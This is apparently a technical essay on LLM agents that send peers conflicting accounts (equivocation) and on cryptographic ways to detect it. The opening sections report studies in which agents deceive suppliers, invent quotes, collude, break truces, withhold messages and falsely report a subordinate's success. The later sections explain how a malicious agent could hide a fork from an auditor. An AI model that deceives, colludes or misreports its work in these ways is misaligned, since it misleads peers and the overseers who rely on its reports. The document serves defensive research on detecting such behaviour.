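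Even the planned deception differed from that in the earlier games. In 61% to 93% of the premeditated rounds, agents sent no deceptive message because they planned to withhold something. Competing agents withdrew from the conversation and hoarded resources. A researcher or peer who checked the messages one by one would have found nothing wrong in those rounds.

Agents in the simulation could choose whether to speak, so their silence was not strictly omission. In the supplier group, however, A owes its result to B, C and D, and if it stayed silent in the same way, a peer would not receive a message it was due. The finding suggests that a group should worry about missing messages at least as much as conflicting ones.

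In the board game So Long Sucker, players have to form alliances and eventually break them. Apart Research's *Deception Scales* reports 146 games among four models, with 107 "private contradictions", in which a player's statements clashed with its private reasoning. That is about one for every 45 of the 4,768 chat messages the players sent. Gemini accounted for 41 of the contradictions, Kimi for 38, Qwen for 19 and GPT-OSS for 9.

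These counts don't reliably show which model deceives most, because when a model writes little in private, researchers have little to compare with its chat. Kimi used the private thinking tool 307 times and Gemini only 89 times. GPT-OSS never used it, so the origin of its nine contradictions is unclear. The measure also compares a player's private writing with its own chat, so it does not show whether the player told two opponents different stories.

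### Agents that write to rivals and suppliers separately

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the company Andon Labs, has private channels, which most of these experiments lack. Typically, four agents run competing vending-machine businesses at one location for a simulated year. They can email one another, but each email goes to a single recipient and there is no group channel, so an agent could easily tell each rival something different.

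*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,583 of these emails from 20 runs with 13 models. A language model classified each email, a program checked the email's factual claims against the simulator's log, and another model call examined the sender's reasoning for signs of intent. By this method, 12.6% of the emails contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Repeating the analysis with judges from two other model families gave 11.5% and 10.4%. About 65% of the flagged emails were flagged for false factual claims, and every run contained at least one flagged email.

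Li and colleagues judged each email without comparing it with what the sender had told other rivals, but their figures give a rough upper limit for one kind of conflict. If an agent tells B that it has paid for a shipment and tells C that it has not, at least one of the two emails is false. About 8% of all emails contained false factual claims, so the false emails in such pairs should make up no more than about 8% of the total, apart from any that the checks missed. This limit does not cover promises, because an agent that offered its last crate of soda to two rivals would contradict itself without misstating anything in the log.

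Most such conflicts would also not count as equivocation, because competing businesses have no obligation to tell each other the same thing. The emails are relevant here because they show what agents do when they write to peers separately and expect nobody to compare the messages.

Published accounts of individual runs contain clearer examples. According to the website Claude World's summary of Andon Labs' results, Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it ordered "exclusively from you" while also buying from competitors, and obtained a 40% price cut. This account is secondhand, but the suppliers could have exposed the lie it describes by comparing their order books. Inc. reports that the same model steered its rivals toward expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how Opus 5 invented quotes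 from competing suppliers, who could have denied them if asked. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with other businesses, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported that all three of these newer models still deceived suppliers, though they did not collude. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments under a written policy.

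An agent in the middle of a hierarchy has a similar opportunity. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026), from the group Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML), tests how a manager agent responds when its subordinate refuses a task. It records whether the manager threatens the subordinate and whether the manager lies about the result. Behavior differed clearly by developer, and Anthropic's models neither made threats nor invented a success. A manager that invents a success tells its superior something the subordinate knows is false. If the superior and subordinate communicate only through the manager, neither will discover the lie.

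The evidence on intent in the vending simulation is mixed. Li and colleagues had reasoning records for 218 of the flagged emails, and only 33 (15%) confirmed that the sender meant to mislead, collude or otherwise misbehave. For false factual claims, the main judge confirmed intent in none of 131 cases, and the two replacement judges confirmed it in four and five. However, the reasoning behind 69 emails that had looked innocent showed that the sender was knowingly misrepresenting something. The records were summaries of the models' reasoning, so both counts could be too low.

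Carelessness could explain many of the false claims. Agents had tools for checking their cash and stock, but rarely checked all the relevant facts before sending an email. They sometimes made false claims even when they had checked. Of the 207 false claims about past payments and product transfers, 137 concerned payments, which the agent could have checked in its bank record. In 73% of those 137 cases, the agent had read the record within the previous simulated day. An agent this unreliable about its own past could give two peers different accounts without planning to.

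Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who studied the same simulation, takes a firmer view. He told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents acted deliberately to increase profits. His examples are unpaid refunds and price-fixing, and Li and colleagues also found most of their confirmed intent in collusion, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Intent is clearer in collusion because an agent can hardly propose a price cartel by mistake, whereas it can easily misremember a payment.

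An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email if the same rival had recently sent it one (the odds were 1.65 times as high). Low stock was similarly associated with misaligned emails, though this association weakened with the replacement judges. Neither association proves a cause, but deception might spread through a group of agents once one member starts.

### Facts that honest agents lose

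Peers can end up with different accounts even if every agent is trying to help. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured this in document reviews, where a lead agent assigns the reading and combines the workers' reports. They planted 73 numerical conflicts in 11 sets of business documents, such as a company's revenue differing between files. The final report was supposed to flag these conflicts. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 did each review twice under three arrangements.

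In the strictest arrangement, each worker read its own share of the documents and the lead could not open any of them. The workers together found both conflicting figures in 301 of 438 cases. They reported both figures to the lead in only 106 of those cases (35.2%), so the lead could not notice the conflict in the other 195.

Workers lost the figures when they summarized what they had read. A worker that sees only one revenue figure has nothing to mark it as unusual, and may leave it out to save space. At least one figure was missing in 73.2% of cases when two workers each read one figure, and in 50.5% when a single worker read both.

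A single agent found fewer complete pairs than the team (50.2% against 68.7% of all cases) but flagged more conflicts in its final report (16.2% against 13.2%). The best result, 24.2%, came from letting the lead read documents itself and decide whether to use workers.

Few of these losses are omissions as defined earlier, because nobody had told the workers which figures the lead would need. But the lead cannot tell them from omissions. If D never receives the result on supplier X, a careless summary along the way is a plausible explanation, and D should consider it before accusing A of withholding the result.

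Zhang and colleagues also looked at the cases in which both figures did reach the lead. The lead flagged 72.2% of the conflicts when one worker had supplied both figures, but only 17.1% when they came from separate workers. A single agent scored 33.3% and 28.6% on the same two groups of cases, so the second group was not much harder. A worker that reported both figures may have pointed out the conflict itself, which would have made the lead's job easier. Even so, the lead usually missed the conflict when it received the two figures from separate workers, so giving one agent all the messages may not be enough to catch equivocation.

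That last comparison includes only about 35 cases with separate workers. The benchmark covers numerical conflicts in 11 tasks, and its strictest arrangement changed several things at once, so the exact percentages may not apply to other work. Also, the workers reported conflicts that already existed in the documents, whereas an equivocating agent creates the conflict.

### Frequency and intent

None of this evidence establishes how often LLM agents equivocate. *AI-LieDar* (2024) uses the word for evasive answers, such as changing the subject, rather than for giving peers different accounts. A single rate might not be very useful anyway, because behavior varied widely between models and between games. In the off-record experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its position on about 9% of turns and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 91% under the same pressure. In the announcement games, the same model could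 be perfectly honest in one game and break its word most of the time in another. An operator would have to test the models it uses in the roles it gives them.

Some agents write down a plan to mislead their peers and then follow it, so current models can equivocate deliberately. But the rate of confirmed intent ranges from over 90% in games that prompt agents for a plan to zero among the false claims in the vending emails, as scored by the main judge. Part of that gap comes from the method, since researchers who ask for plans will find more of them than those who read summaries of reasoning. Another part is probably that some false claims were simple mistakes.

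A direct test would not be hard to build. An agent would have to give the same report to two peers over separate private channels, with each peer wanting to hear something different. Researchers could compare the two messages, then repeat the test with peers who want to hear the same thing to see how many contradictions arise by accident. The vending emails might already contain some evidence, which researchers could look for by grouping each sender's messages by subject and date and checking them for contradictions.

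## What peers can detect without a common transcript

If A sends different results to different peers, they can find out only by telling each other what they received. Without signatures, they cannot verify each other's reports. In a group of three, unverified reports are not enough to establish what A sent, even if only one member is Byzantine.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, studied how one sender can pass a value to a group when some members, possibly including the sender, are faulty. They required all honest recipients to accept the same value, and to accept the value the sender sent if the sender is honest. They assumed a reliable network in which every message arrives unaltered, the recipient knows who sent it, and the recipient notices if an expected message does not come. But the messages are "oral", so an agent passing on another agent's message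 can change it without leaving a trace. Ordinary A2A messages are oral in this sense because they carry no signature.

### Three agents without signatures

Suppose A reports on supplier X to B and C, who then tell each other what A said. Three cases matter:

- *C lies.* A is honest and sends "passed" to both, but C tells B that A said "failed".
- *A equivocates.* A sends "passed" to B and "failed" to C, and both honestly report what they received.
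- *B lies.* A is honest and sends "failed" to both, but B tells C that A said "passed".

Whether C lies or A equivocates, B receives "passed" from A and a report from C that A said "failed". If C is lying, A is honest, so B must accept "passed". B can't tell the two cases apart, so it must also accept "passed" when A equivocates. Likewise, C can't distinguish A's equivocation from a lie by B, so it must accept "failed" in both cases. When A equivocates, B and C are both honest but accept opposite results, which breaks the first requirement.

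B might try to avoid this by rejecting both versions and declaring A faulty. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, explains that this fails if C is the liar, because B has then rejected an honest sender's message. Rejecting both versions would also give any agent an easy way to discredit A.

Further discussion does not help if the dishonest agent sticks to its story. A insists that it sent C "passed", C insists that it received "failed", and B hears the same argument whoever is lying. Lamport and colleagues warn that such informal reasoning often leads to errors, and cite a rigorous proof in an earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980). According to a note on that paper's web page, people generally assumed before it that a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty processor.

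B does learn that either A or C is Byzantine. It just can't find out which.

### Four agents and the 3f + 1 bound

With a fourth agent, D, the group can agree. A sends its result to B, C and D. Each of those three tells the other two what it received, and each accepts the majority among the three values it now holds.

If A is honest and D lies, B receives "passed" from A and C but "failed" from D, so B accepts "passed", and so does C. If A sends "passed" to B and C but "failed" to D, all three recipients end up with two copies of "passed" and one of "failed". They all accept "passed", including D, even though A sent it "failed". If A sends three different results, no result has a majority, and all three recipients use a default they agreed on beforehand, such as "no result".

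The group has now agreed on a value, but B and C still don't know who was at fault, because they see the same messages whether D lied or A equivocated. D knows that A equivocated. It received "failed", while B and C both report "passed", so if A were honest, B and C would both be lying, which is impossible if at most one agent is Byzantine. D cannot convince B or C of this, because a lying D would make the same accusation. D's certainty depends on the limit of one Byzantine agent. Dolev points out that without assuming such a limit, a recipient whose copy differs from everyone else's can never rule out that it and the sender are the only reliable members.

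Lamport and colleagues show that a group exchanging oral messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine ones. They derive this bound from the three-agent case, in which no method can tolerate one dishonest member. If six agents could tolerate two Byzantine members, three operators could run two agents each and tolerate one dishonest operator, who would control only two agents. This would contradict the three-agent result. The same argument rules out tolerating f Byzantine members in any group of 3f or fewer.

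Approximate agreement needs just as many members as exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues show that the bound still holds if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, so it also applies to agents that only need to agree on an approximate delivery date. The number of messages also rises quickly, because each additional Byzantine member the agents want to tolerate requires another round of relaying. Four agents with f = 1 exchange nine messages to distribute one value, and seven agents with f = 2 exchange 156.

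These guarantees apply to software that copies and counts messages exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked LLM agents to agree on a number by discussing it. The agents did not reliably agree even when none was Byzantine, and larger groups did worse. It seems safer to leave the relaying and counting to ordinary code around the model.

### What signatures change

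If A signs its messages, C can forward the signed message instead of describing it, and B can check it.

Signatures let B distinguish the cases it could not tell apart before. If A is honest and C lies, C cannot produce a "failed" signed by A, so B ignores C's claim. If A equivocates, C forwards the signed "failed" and B forwards the signed "passed". Both then hold two conflicting messages that only the holder of A's key could have signed, so both know that A is Byzantine and can apply the same rule, such as treating X as unchecked. Three agents are enough to handle one Byzantine member, and Lamport and colleagues prove that, with signatures and bounded delays, the method works for any number of Byzantine members.

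The two messages together are a *proof of equivocation*. B can show them to D, an operator or anyone else who has A's public key, and none of them needs to trust B.

The signature must cover the slot as well as the content. Otherwise, C could keep a signed "supplier X failed" from last year's check and present it as conflicting with this year's "passed". Lamport and colleagues recommend adding sequence numbers so that no two messages are the same.

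### When the two versions never meet

Peers can prove that A equivocated only if one honest party holds two validly signed messages from A for the same slot with incompatible contents. Signing the messages does not ensure that any honest party receives both. That party can be an agent, a user or an auditor who collects messages afterwards. A Byzantine agent that holds both can withhold them. The result on equivocation by Laws and colleagues likewise applies only once the auditor has both messages.

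In some networks, peers who receive conflicting messages never get to compare them. Suppose A is the orchestrator, and B, C and D have no channels to one another. A sends B a signed "passed" and D a signed "failed". B can only tell D what it received by sending a message through A. If B signs that message, A cannot alter it, but A can drop it, and D will not know that B tried. B and D may therefore miss the conflict however good their comparison software is.

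Lamport and colleagues show that signed messages are enough to guarantee agreement among honest agents if every pair of them is connected by a path of honest agents, however many Byzantine agents there are elsewhere. They also show that nothing can guarantee agreement between two honest recipients who can reach each other only through Byzantine agents.

Oral messages require a better-connected network. Dolev proves that f must be less than a third of the group and less than half of the network's *connectivity*, the smallest number of agents whose removal splits the network. For example, four agents in a ring, with B and D at opposite corners and A and C between them, meet the 3f + 1 bound for f = 1. But removing A and C cuts B off from D, so the connectivity is only 2, and the ring can't tolerate even one Byzantine agent. A can filter messages to keep B and D on different versions, and they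 can't tell whether A or C is responsible. With signatures, C can expose A by carrying both versions across the ring.

Operators who check a system's configuration in advance can also check that any two peers due the same message have a path between them that avoids its sender. In the orchestrator example, one extra channel between B and D would be enough to expose the conflict, provided B and D use it. Gossip, in which peers routinely exchange short summaries of what they have seen, is one way to make sure they do.

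### Faults that peers can prove, suspect or never see

In *The Fault Detection Problem*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009) worked out which kinds of misconduct honest agents can detect in principle. They assume that agents sign their messages and that messages between honest agents eventually arrive, but with no known time limit. The honest agents pool their evidence and ask whether a particular set of suspects contains a faulty agent. Every fault then falls into one of four classes.

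| Class | Exact condition | What honest agents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | The messages they sent and received are impossible if they and the suspects are all honest | Prove it |
| Omission | Those messages are possible, but not once the absence of other messages also counts as evidence | Suspect it |
| Ambiguous | The evidence shows that somebody is faulty, but the suspects could all be honest | Widen the set of suspects |
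| Non-observable | The evidence is possible even if everyone is honest | Nothing |

In the paper's example of an ambiguous fault, two agents each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which adds them and sends the sum to a fourth. If the fourth agent receives 23, it knows that at least one of the other three is faulty, but not whether the third is to blame. B was in much the same position when C contradicted A and it had no other evidence.

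Equivocation is a commission fault if both signed versions reach honest agents, because an honest A would never sign both. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov assume that honest agents can always reach each other. In the orchestrator example they can't, so the evidence exists but nobody can put it together. If one version reaches only an accomplice who never reveals or uses it, the equivocation is non-observable.

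*Omission* includes failing to send a message to some peers as well as failing to send it to anybody. Honest agents can only suspect an omission, because the missing message may still arrive. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), a system that makes networked computers accountable for what they send, therefore separates "suspected" agents from "exposed" ones. Honest agents have proof that an exposed agent misbehaved, whereas a suspected agent can clear itself by responding. Until it does, honest agents can refuse to deal with it.

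An agent has firmer grounds for suspicion when it knows how long a message should take. Lamport and colleagues calculate that an agent must wait k(μ + τ) from the start of the exchange, where k is the number of signatures on the message, μ is the longest time an honest agent needs to produce and deliver it, and τ is the largest difference between two clocks. If μ is one minute and τ is five seconds, D should receive A's result through C, signed by both, within 2 minutes and 10 seconds. After that, D knows that somebody failed to send it. B still has only D's word that nothing arrived, but it can ask A for the message and forward it to D.

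*Reordering* can fall into several classes. If A numbers its messages differently for different peers, it is equivocating, and peers can prove it. If A only delays C's copy, as in the budget approval example, the reordering is non-observable unless A exceeds a time limit. Peers can detect more if agents sign statements about the order in which they received messages, because A might then sign one order for B and another for C.

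If A tells every peer the same lie, the lie is also non-observable when the peers have only A's messages. Haeberlen and colleagues compare this to a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale.

Language models complicate all of this because it is often hard to say what an honest agent would have written. *PeerReview* checks a computer by running its recorded inputs through a reference copy of its software and comparing the outputs. An LLM may give a different answer each time it runs, so a mismatch would prove little. The rule that an agent may sign only one message per slot is still easy to check, however the agent produced the text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) therefore goes too far, at least for equivocation, when it concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to LLM agents because their outputs are random and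 their reasoning is opaque. The survey also objects that the number of compromised agents can grow while a system runs. This is a serious problem for the 3f + 1 bound, but it matters less for a proof of equivocation, which is valid whatever f is.

Detection costs extra messages. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov calculate how many messages honest agents must send, in the worst case, for each message in the original protocol:

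- *Commission faults* cost f + 2 messages. Besides the original, f + 1 agents receive a copy, so at least one honest agent sees everything.
- *Omission faults* cost 3f + 4. Each of the f + 1 collectors also forwards the message to its recipient and receives a copy back, so that it knows the message arrived.

Both figures assume that f + 2 is less than n. For the supplier group, with n = 4 and f = 1, they come to three and seven messages. If all honest agents must also end up blaming the same agents, commission faults require no more messages than before, because a proof stays valid once found. Suspicions of omission can turn out to be wrong after every message, and the honest agents have to update one another each time. If at least half the group may be Byzantine, the figure for omission faults rises to (n − 1)². In a group of ten with f = 5, that is 81 messages instead of 19, while commission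 faults require seven. *PeerReview* reduces its own overhead considerably by accepting a high probability of detection instead of certainty.

### Whether a split that nobody sees does harm

Haeberlen and colleagues argue in *PeerReview* that a fault no honest node can observe is "of little practical relevance", because the faulty nodes then behave toward honest ones as if they were correct. This argument is convincing when an accomplice receives a conflicting message and never uses it.

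A conflict can do harm even when nobody can see it. Suppose B and D buy equipment for two factories of the same company, and can communicate only through A. The company needs one shipment of pumps. A tells B "supplier X passed, order the pumps there", and tells D "supplier X failed, order them from Y". B pays X a nonrefundable deposit and D pays one to Y, so the company has paid two deposits for the one shipment it needs. Both acted correctly on a validly signed message, and neither will ever see the other's. Haeberlen and colleagues' argument doesn't cover this case, since B and D each received half of the evidence, but in practice the conflict is just as invisible.

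Even a message that reaches only an accomplice can do damage if the accomplice can act outside the group. Suppose the accomplice, C, controls the company's bank account. A tells B and D that X failed, but sends C a signed "passed, pay the deposit", and C pays. No honest agent has received anything suspicious. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov treat what an agent does through its own local connections as invisible to the others, which would normally include a bank transfer. The operator could change that by having the payment software require A's signed approval and share a copy with the group. The software would then be an honest party holding the second version, which B could compare with its own.

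Detection may also come too late. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that accountability alone is not enough when a fault has serious, irreversible effects, such as a cash machine paying out money. Laws and colleagues say that their protocol detects forks, in which an agent continues one task in two incompatible ways, but does not prevent them. If B and D compared their messages the day after paying, they could prove that A equivocated and remove it from the group, but they would not get their deposits back.

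B and D therefore need to compare messages before an irreversible action, or use a protocol such as reliable broadcast, which ensures that either all honest agents accept the same message or none accepts any. Prevention can require a larger group than detection. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2006) estimates that a system needs 3f + 1 machines to hide the effects of f faulty ones, but only f + 1 to detect them. A group could reasonably rely on detection for routine reports and keep the more demanding protocols for payments, deletions and other steps it cannot reverse.

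## Signed and linked messages as proof

A group that relies on detection needs evidence that outlasts the task. If A signed "passed" for B and "failed" for D, someone must later be able to show that both messages came from A and were about the same step. Laws and colleagues designed a protocol for this, the *Verified Execution Trace*, for hop-by-hop systems, where a task passes from agent to agent.

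### What each message contains

Every user and agent has a secret signing key, and a public directory ties the matching public keys to their owners' identities. The user starts a task with a signed message, m₀, which contains the task, a unique identifier for it, a deadline and a list of the agents allowed to work on it. The agent that handles step i then signs a message with ten fields:

mᵢ = (task identifier, timestamp, step number i, deadline, sender, receiver, result of this step, remaining work, allowed agents, H(mᵢ₋₁))

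The last field, H(mᵢ₋₁), is the hash of the previous message. The sender signs a hash of the whole of mᵢ, so the signature covers the slot (the task identifier and step number) as well as the content. The sender then adds the message and signature to the trace and forwards all of it. Every later agent can therefore read every earlier result, which would be a problem if A's report included bank records that D may not see.

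Signatures alone would stop other agents from altering A's message, but A could still sign a new version later. Suppose A tells B in message m₁ that supplier X passed, B orders pumps, and X goes bankrupt. A can sign a new m₁ that says "failed", but B's message m₂ contains the hash of the original. The new m₁ does not match that hash, and A cannot change m₂ to match without B's key.

The hash chain protects less if one party controls everything. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, describes a similar signed log for LLM agents that criticize one another's answers. He warns that whoever controls the storage could change an entry and recompute every later hash, and he recommends depositing the latest hash externally, such as with a time-stamping authority. In a trace with independent signers, each honest agent's signature partly serves the same purpose, because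 it fixes everything before it. Dishonest agents can still rewrite their own messages at the end of the trace if no honest agent has signed after them.

### What the next agent and the auditor check

The receiving agent checks the trace before it starts work. An operator can have it verify only the immediate sender's signature, which takes less computation, or every signature and hash link. The *auditor*, a party the user trusts, checks the whole trace after the task ends.

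| Property | Next agent | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | The user's and the immediate sender's, or all of them in full mode | All of them |
| Hash links | All of them in full mode only | All of them |
| Identities | The sender and receiver match the message, and both are on the allowed list | Every participant is on the allowed list, and the receiver of each message sent the next one |
| The user's terms | Identifier, deadline and allowed list match m₀ | The same, for every message |
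| Time and order | The deadline has not passed, the timestamp is plausible, and the step number matches the message's position | Timestamps never run backward, steps are consecutive from 0, and all came before the deadline |
| Repeats | The agent has not already accepted this task and step | Not part of the check on a single trace |
| Completion | Not applicable | The last message is addressed to the user and contains the result |

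These checks catch an agent that rewrites the user's task or edits the record of completed work, but they miss equivocation because each of A's two versions can appear in a valid trace. To detect equivocation, the auditor has to compare traces with one another.

### The two messages that convict A

Suppose the user sends task 17, "check supplier X and order the pumps", to A. A should check X and pass the ordering to one successor. Instead, it signs two versions of step 1.

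| Field | Message to B | Message to D |
|---|---|---|
| Task identifier | 17 | 17 |
| Timestamp | 10:02 | 10:03 |
| Step | 1 | 1 |
| Deadline | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| Sender | A | A |
| Receiver | B | D |
| Result | Supplier X passed the check | Supplier X failed the check |
| Remaining work | Order the pumps from X | Order the pumps from Y |
| Allowed agents | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Previous message | H(m₀) | H(m₀) |

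B and D each run their checks, and both messages pass. D has no record of accepting step 1 of task 17, because only B accepted the other version. B and D both order pumps and report to the user, who now has two results for one task and sends both traces to the auditor. The auditor finds two different messages with the same task, step and sender, both with valid signatures from A, which proves equivocation. Both messages contain the hash of m₀, so they also form a fork.

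The rule is stricter than the definition of equivocation for free text, under which two differently worded messages may still agree. A difference in any field counts, including the receiver. If A sent the same honest report to B, C and D as three separate step-1 messages, those messages would count as proof that A equivocated. To send a common message under this protocol, a group would need to list all the recipients in one message and send each of them an identical copy. If B never answers, A also cannot offer the same step to C instead, because changing the receiver changes the message.

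### What the two theorems guarantee

Laws and colleagues assume that it is infeasible to forge signatures or find two messages with the same hash. They also assume that each public key belongs to the agent it names, that users are honest, that the auditor is trustworthy and that malicious agents do not collude.

*Theorem 1* concerns the integrity of a trace. It states that a malicious agent has only a negligible chance of getting the auditor to accept a trace with either of two defects:

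- a message that carries an honest agent's valid signature but that this agent never produced, or
- an honest agent's message placed after a different message from the one it actually followed.

The proof shows that either defect would require breaking the cryptography. Someone could attach B's valid signature to a false message only by forging the signature or finding a text with the same hash as one B signed. They could put a false predecessor before B's message only by finding a text whose hash matches the one B included. The theorem protects honest agents' messages but does not restrict what a malicious agent writes in its own, so both of A's traces satisfy it.

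*Theorem 2* covers equivocation. If the auditor holds two different messages with the same task identifier, step and sender A, and both signatures are valid under A's key, then A is malicious, except with negligible probability. An honest agent records the steps it has accepted and acts on each step of a task only once, so it signs at most one message per step. If A were honest, someone would have had to forge A's signature or find a matching hash to produce the other message, and neither is feasible.

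The argument for Theorem 2 holds even if malicious agents collude, because B and D together are no better at forging A's signature than B alone. Collusion matters at an earlier stage, when accomplices can keep the second message from reaching the auditor. The argument does depend on the link between keys and identities. If A could join under two names, it could sign "passed" as one agent and "failed" as another, and the theorem would not apply.

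Outsiders can check this proof only because A used digital signatures. *uBFT* (2022), a design for replicating a service across several machines, distinguishes signatures from message authentication codes, which rely on a key that sender and receiver share. D could not use such a code to convince B, because D shares the key with A and could have written the message itself.

Other systems similarly use a pair of conflicting signatures as proof. *VCT* (2026) addresses an LLM service that shows one user's devices different versions of the account's conversation history. Two records with different values for that history, each signed by both the user and the server, prove that the service equivocated. In *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026), participants contribute to a shared result in rounds. Anyone who sees two conflicting entries from the same sender combines them into a proof,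 in a fixed order so that everyone builds an identical one. Participants who hold both entries ignore them at once, and the proof then excludes the sender from every round.

### Proofs of equivocation on Ethereum

The Ethereum blockchain has used such proofs for years. Its validators put down a deposit, then propose and vote on blocks of transactions. eth2book.info's *Slashing* explains that a validator may not propose two different blocks at the same height or cast certain conflicting votes. If someone includes evidence of a violation in a block, the network takes part of the offender's deposit and expels the offender. The participant who includes the evidence earns a reward, which gives strangers a reason to look for conflicts.

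According to eth2book.info, every known case on Ethereum but one came from an operator, rather than an attacker, who ran the same keys on two machines at once, perhaps to avoid downtime. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports that 39 validators lost money on September 10, 2025, because their owner, Ankr, accidentally started a parallel copy of them during maintenance. *Validating Labelled State Transition and Message Production Systems* (2022) describes an equivocating component as behaving as if it ran several copies of the protocol, which most of the offenders on Ethereum were actually doing.

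Operators of LLM agents could easily make the same mistake. If A's operator keeps a backup copy of A with the same key, and each copy has its own record of accepted steps, both may answer step 1 of task 17. The model will probably word the two answers differently, and the timestamps may differ even if the words match. A would then count as malicious under Theorem 2, although its operator was only careless. To avoid this, all copies of an agent should share one record of the messages they have signed, so that a retry repeats the earlier message exactly.

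### Finding a fork when one branch disappears

In the supplier example, both branches reached the user, but a more careful A could hide one. Suppose A tells D that X failed and asks it to order from Y and then return the task. D places the order and returns the task to A, which drops it. The user receives only B's result, with a trace that passes every check.

D still has the trace it received, including A's signed "failed". The auditor can ask every agent on the allowed list for all the traces it has seen for task 17. The user's trace contains one version of step 1 and D's contains the other, so Theorem 2 applies. A may refuse to answer, or may hand over only part of its history, but the auditor does not need A's copy. The auditor will find any branch that has reached an honest agent, provided the agent kept the trace.

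However, an audit happens only when someone requests it. Laws and colleagues suggest that a user can call in the auditor when an answer looks wrong, a task takes unusually long or information seems to have leaked, but a hidden fork may give the user none of these signs. An operator worried about forks would therefore have to collect traces routinely, or at least for a random sample of tasks, contacting every allowed agent each time.

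The protocol cannot prevent the fork because D cannot detect it when accepting the task. D's trace contains the user's message and one message from A, and neither mentions B. D's own record only stops D from accepting the same step twice.

### From a chain to parallel subtasks

The version of the protocol for parallel subtasks replaces the step number with references to earlier messages, each giving the message's sender and hash. Suppose A asks B to examine X's finances and C to examine X's delivery record, and D combines their findings. D's message would refer to B's and C's messages, which both refer to A's. The receiver can verify just the immediate sender's signature or the signatures on all earlier messages. The auditor uses the references to rebuild the whole graph of messages.

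Theorem 2 does not carry over directly, because it relies on step numbers. A signs two different messages that both refer to m₀ when it divides a task honestly, and also when it tells B "passed" and C "failed". The references alone do not distinguish the two cases, and Laws and colleagues do not restate the theorem for the extended protocol.

*Validating Labelled State Transition and Message Production Systems* explains that *CBC Casper*, a family of designs for blockchain agreement, counts two blocks from one component as equivocation if neither is in the other's justification. A multi-agent system could apply the same rule by requiring each agent to refer to its own previous message as well as to the work it builds on. A's request to C would then contain the hash of its earlier request to B. Two messages signed by A would prove misconduct if neither led back to the other.

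The rule would force A to keep a single history, but that history could still contain a contradiction. A could sign "passed" for B, then sign "failed" for C in a message that properly references the first. C would at least know that an earlier message exists and could ask A or B for it. The group would still need a shared slot for the verdict on X to turn the contradiction into a proof.

### How the protocol performed in tests

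Laws and colleagues tested the protocol on AgentNet, an existing hop-by-hop system, with four agents per group and tasks from HiddenBench. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced this benchmark of 65 decisions, such as where to evacuate a town. All agents receive some facts that favor a wrong option, and each also receives a fact the others lack, so they can find the right option only by pooling their facts. Across the 15 models in the original study, groups reached 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with all the facts reached 80.7%.

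Each group in the new tests trained on 20 tasks, then attempted 20 others five times each. Without an attacker, groups running gpt-6.1-sol solved 91% of the tasks and groups running the smaller Qwen3.8-27B-FP8 solved 38%. The cryptography added only milliseconds to tasks that took gpt-6.1-sol about 45 seconds on average, almost all of it spent on calls to the model. Laws and colleagues therefore recommend that agents verify the full trace at every step.

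In the attack tests, which used gpt-6.1-sol, one randomly chosen agent was malicious. The blame set is the set of agents that the evidence implicates. It included the attacker in 98% of cases on average over 13 attacks (recall). Average precision was 83%, because four of the attacks broke a cryptographic check on a link between two agents, and the protocol then includes both in the blame set.

While the task was running, the cryptographic checks caught those four attacks, which included edits to the user's task and to the record of completed work. In the other nine, the attacker followed the protocol but gave wrong answers, wasted time or extracted private information. Another LLM then read a summary of each step and named a culprit. It was right about 97% of the time on average, and its lowest accuracy was 83%, when the attacker passed a false intermediate result to the next agent.

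On seven of these attacks, the auditor found the attacker 96% of the time with the new prompt, compared with 64% with a prompt adapted from earlier work on accidental failures. The new prompt stated that exactly one agent was an adversary and required the model to name one even if none looked obviously malicious. The tests therefore do not show how often the auditor would accuse an innocent agent in a group without an attacker.

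None of the 13 attacks was a fork, so the 98% does not measure equivocation detection. In the closest attack, an agent tampered with the list of completed work, but it altered a record that others had signed, and the next agent could see the damage. In a fork, every branch looks intact. The LLM auditor would also have trouble detecting a fork because it reads one trace at a time. Ordinary code can reliably compare two signed messages, but it is unclear how often the auditor would obtain both. A test could have the malicious agent start two branches and drop one, then count how often the fork can be detected from the other agents' histories.

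### What a signature cannot show

The two messages about task 17 prove that A broke the rules, but they do not show whether supplier X passed, because A signed both "passed" and "failed". The group still needs someone other than A to check X. If A had told every agent the same lie, its messages would not have conflicted.

*PCM* shows that checking signatures does little to stop false claims. Its benchmark contains 712 lies, such as a report that tests passed when they failed, or that a person approved a refund when nobody did. A receiver that verified only the sender's signature accepted 643 of them (90.3%). When messages also had to carry records written by someone other than the agent, the receiver accepted 10. All 10 cited events that had happened but were later undone, as if A cited a check that X passed in March but failed in June.

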